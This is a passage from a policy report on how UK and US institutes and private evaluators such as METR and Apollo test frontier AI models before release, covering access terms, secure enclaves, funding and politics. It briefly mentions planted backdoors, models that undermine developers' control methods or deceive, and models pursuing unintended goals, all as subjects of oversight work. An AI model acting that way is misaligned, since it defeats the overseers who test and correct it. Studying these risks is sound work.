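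A short window can also end the work just as it becomes useful. In UK AISI's 2024 plan, a worrying result from the automated tests leads to one or two weeks of manual testing, including new attacks designed for that model. Further worrying results lead to a third round, which is the most thorough. All three rounds could take about seven weeks, with two for the first, two for the second and perhaps three for the last. If the company allowed only two weeks, UK AISI would know it had reason to worry but not how serious the danger was. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which under this plan was enough to run the automated tests but probably not to check and report the results. The automated tests could also miss an ability that later rounds would have found, and UK AISI did not know how often this would happen.

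UK AISI saves time by preparing before a model arrives. Its staff write down their methods and comparisons, draft the report and have reviewers approve both, so they can start testing as soon as they get access. This works well for dangers they expect, but if a model does something unexpected, they still need time to design a test for it.

### Staff, secrecy and publication

UK AISI wants regular talks with the company staff who have the most experience of testing the model, who can explain which prompts and tools work best and share their own results. If the model scored 60% on a set of tasks in the company's tests but 30% in the institute's, the institute would suspect a fault in its own set-up. Without the company's figure, it might report that the model was much weaker than it was.

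Staffing also limits how much testing the institute can do. Expert red-teaming takes so much effort that testers usually try each scenario only once, and studies with human volunteers are too slow to cover every danger. A small team must choose between running automated tests on many models and examining a few closely.

To protect companies' secrets, UK AISI divides its staff into groups with listed members, who see only the information they need. It gives each company and each pre-release test its own code name. Keeping its own tests secret from the companies is harder, because a developer can't fix a weakness unless the testers show it part of the attack. In 2024 UK AISI was still working out how much of its method to reveal.

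When nobody publishes the results, outsiders cannot tell a model that did well from one that testers barely examined, and other researchers cannot check the results for mistakes. The developer also gets no public credit if its model did well, though it may be glad to keep a bad result private.

### Testing without exposing the model or the questions

Companies would have less reason to limit access if testing carried less risk of a leak. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops and consulted 39 experts, some from AI companies, about how to reduce that risk. Google supported the project. Their paper covers private evaluators, not government regulators, so its conclusions may need changes for testers who use classified information or answer to an intelligence agency.

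The researchers rated several kinds of access against risks such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords. They considered permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. This category includes fine-tuning, one of UK AISI's main requests, which may explain why companies hesitate to allow it. They rated ordinary queries among the least dangerous, although a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. The ratings rely on expert judgement because companies disclose few incidents.

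Model weights can leak without a sophisticated attack. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

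Developers can avoid a leak like Meta's by letting testers run the model in a secure facility or through a controlled connection instead of giving them a copy. They can also set testers' accounts to expire when the test ends and confine fine-tuning to an isolated copy of the model.

Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators log test sessions and review them. This would help detect theft but could reveal the test questions, which UK AISI wants to keep private. A company might instead record only who connected, when, and how much data left the system. A third party could keep the full log and open it only after a suspected breach.

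A secure enclave, one of the paper's recommended protections against theft, could hide the model from the testers and the questions from the developer. It is a protected part of a computer's hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. A test could work like this:

1. The developer and the testers agree on a program to run the test, and both inspect it.
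2. The hardware produces a signed record showing that it is running that exact program.
3. Both sides check the record. The developer then loads the encrypted model, and the testers load their encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test, sends the answers to the testers alone and deletes the rest.

Testing inside an enclave suits a fixed list of questions better than red-teaming, in which people read each reply before deciding what to try next. The program also has to return the full answers, not just a score. In 2024 the British and American testers found faults in their set-up by reading the results, which they could not have done from a score alone. Enclaves are not perfectly secure, because attackers can sometimes work out what a chip is processing from its timing or power use.

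The US centre, then called CAISI, began work on such methods in March 2026, when it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for sharing data securely. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will study how to run evaluations when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential. They will use OpenMined's PySyft, which Executive Gov describes as a tool for analysing non-public information without seeing it. NIST did not announce plans to test any particular frontier model this way, so it is too early to say whether the method will persuade developers to give deeper access.

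### The US centre's capacity

The American centre has to pay for its testers, computing and security from $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but may spend the money over several years.

The centre has also lost two directors. In April 2026 the White House abruptly asked the first, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only days in the job. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

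In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The White House had already told it to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued to test models for the government. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as publishing no research. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the centre's page. The halt may therefore not have covered foreign models, or the assessment may have come before it.

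Jake Taylor, who helped set up the centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants the centre to publish some of its evaluations and keep others classified. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) addresses the objection that this would show an adversary what to evade. Taylor replies that the encryption methods protecting federal systems are public too. The comparison is imperfect, since knowing an encryption method is little use without the key, but the centre could publish its methods and results and keep only the test questions secret.

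White House officials have also taken more control of the centre. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press's sources described a looser arrangement in which the centre's officials report informally to a White House office.

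All this weakens the government's position when it bargains with companies for access. The centre mainly offers companies its testers' work, and a small team may not be able to promise a thorough report before launch. Without publishing its findings, the centre cannot give companies public credit. A company also has less reason to rely on an informal promise if the director may be gone in a few months.

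Confidentiality is also harder to promise. Cairncross's office asked OpenAI to restrict one model and reportedly asked companies to withhold others from Britain. A developer might hesitate to show a weakness to testers who report to that office. Critics also worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. The two concerns are compatible, since political control could make the centre harsh towards companies that are out of favour and lenient towards others.

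Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to President Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Its budget was still $10 million in November. Closer ties to the president might also help the centre offer larger inducements, because a White House official could ask other departments to supply them. This is a reasonable argument for giving the centre political support, but that support does not require White House officials to oversee its findings.

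OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI values the testing, or prefers a civilian tester to the security agencies.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators obtained some of the access that governments lack. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions.

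When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it relied on written answers, interviews with key employees and internal documents that the company shared. An evaluator with access to internal systems can also find documents it did not know to ask for.

OpenAI announced a different arrangement on 16 November, with four organisations that each study a particular subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to control them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from the non-profit will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception in a six-week pilot. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during a large training run, and the company Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings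 during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but that Goodfire will also publish its findings.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and Apollo's come mostly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

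| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Information off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI chooses the employees; Apollo can suggest some |
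| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence it prints |

A narrow scope can help an evaluator finish a difficult study in four months, but the evaluator could miss a problem in a model or period that the agreement leaves out. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators access like an employee's.

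Most of Anthropic's evaluators do not have METR's rights either. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only one in the top tier so far.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, though those examiners work for the state and a bank cannot choose them or send them away. Anthropic chose METR, and the Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

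Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn has asked what role government testing plays if companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Governments still have secret knowledge of threats and independence from the companies, but they will probably find it harder to bargain for access by offering general testing expertise.

### Whether release is the wrong moment to test

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* challenged the focus on testing just before release. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Spies or criminals might steal it, an employee might secretly misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps even during training. Testing just before launch makes sense for cars or toys because they mainly endanger the people who use them, but by the time testers see a finished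 AI model, the company may have been taking these risks for months.

The break-in at Hugging Face in summer 2026 supports this argument. It happened while OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities, so a review before release would have come too late to prevent it. According to Taylor, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to those tests. But the incident also shows that tests can cause the harm they are meant to prevent, so earlier testing needs secure containment.

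METR called tests before release probably necessary, because they can prevent harm by customers, such as cybercrime. It also wanted companies to put more effort into other measures, including forecasting a model's abilities before training and testing it before employees use it widely. Testing does little to stop theft, and someone could still steal the weights even after a company takes a model away from its customers or staff. METR therefore recommended securing the weights before developing even more powerful models.

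Stix and colleagues propose that companies send government officials with security clearances a description of a model's abilities and safeguards before using it internally. The companies would also test whether the model was secretly pursuing its own goals and set rules on which employees could use it. Officials who received the description could decide when to ask for access, even if the company never planned to release the model.

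A government that wanted continuous access would need to decide when to test, because there might be no launch date to plan around. UK AISI has suggested testing when a model surpasses the previous best during training, and again after major updates or when outsiders find new ways to draw out its abilities. Testers would need access to checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) and to records of how employees and AI agents used the model. Private evaluators can already do some of this. METR has studied newly trained models inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic before the public knew about them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

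Continuous testing might cost a developer less than a review at launch. In the invented example above, a test that caused no delay cost the developer $5 million in expected losses from leaks and brought it $15 million in benefits. The chance of a leak could triple, from 0.1% to 0.3%, before the developer lost money. But testers would see more unfinished models and more of the company's research, so each leak could do more damage.

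The government would need more people. Taylor thinks the American effort made a mistake in 2023 by not placing testers inside the companies, though it had neither the money nor the access to do so. Taylor now wants Congress to fund such teams. Thirty testers, six at each of five companies, would cost $9 million a year if each cost $300,000, including equipment and security. That is almost the centre's entire budget. UK AISI could afford a team of that size more easily, but it would have to place its testers inside companies that are mostly American.
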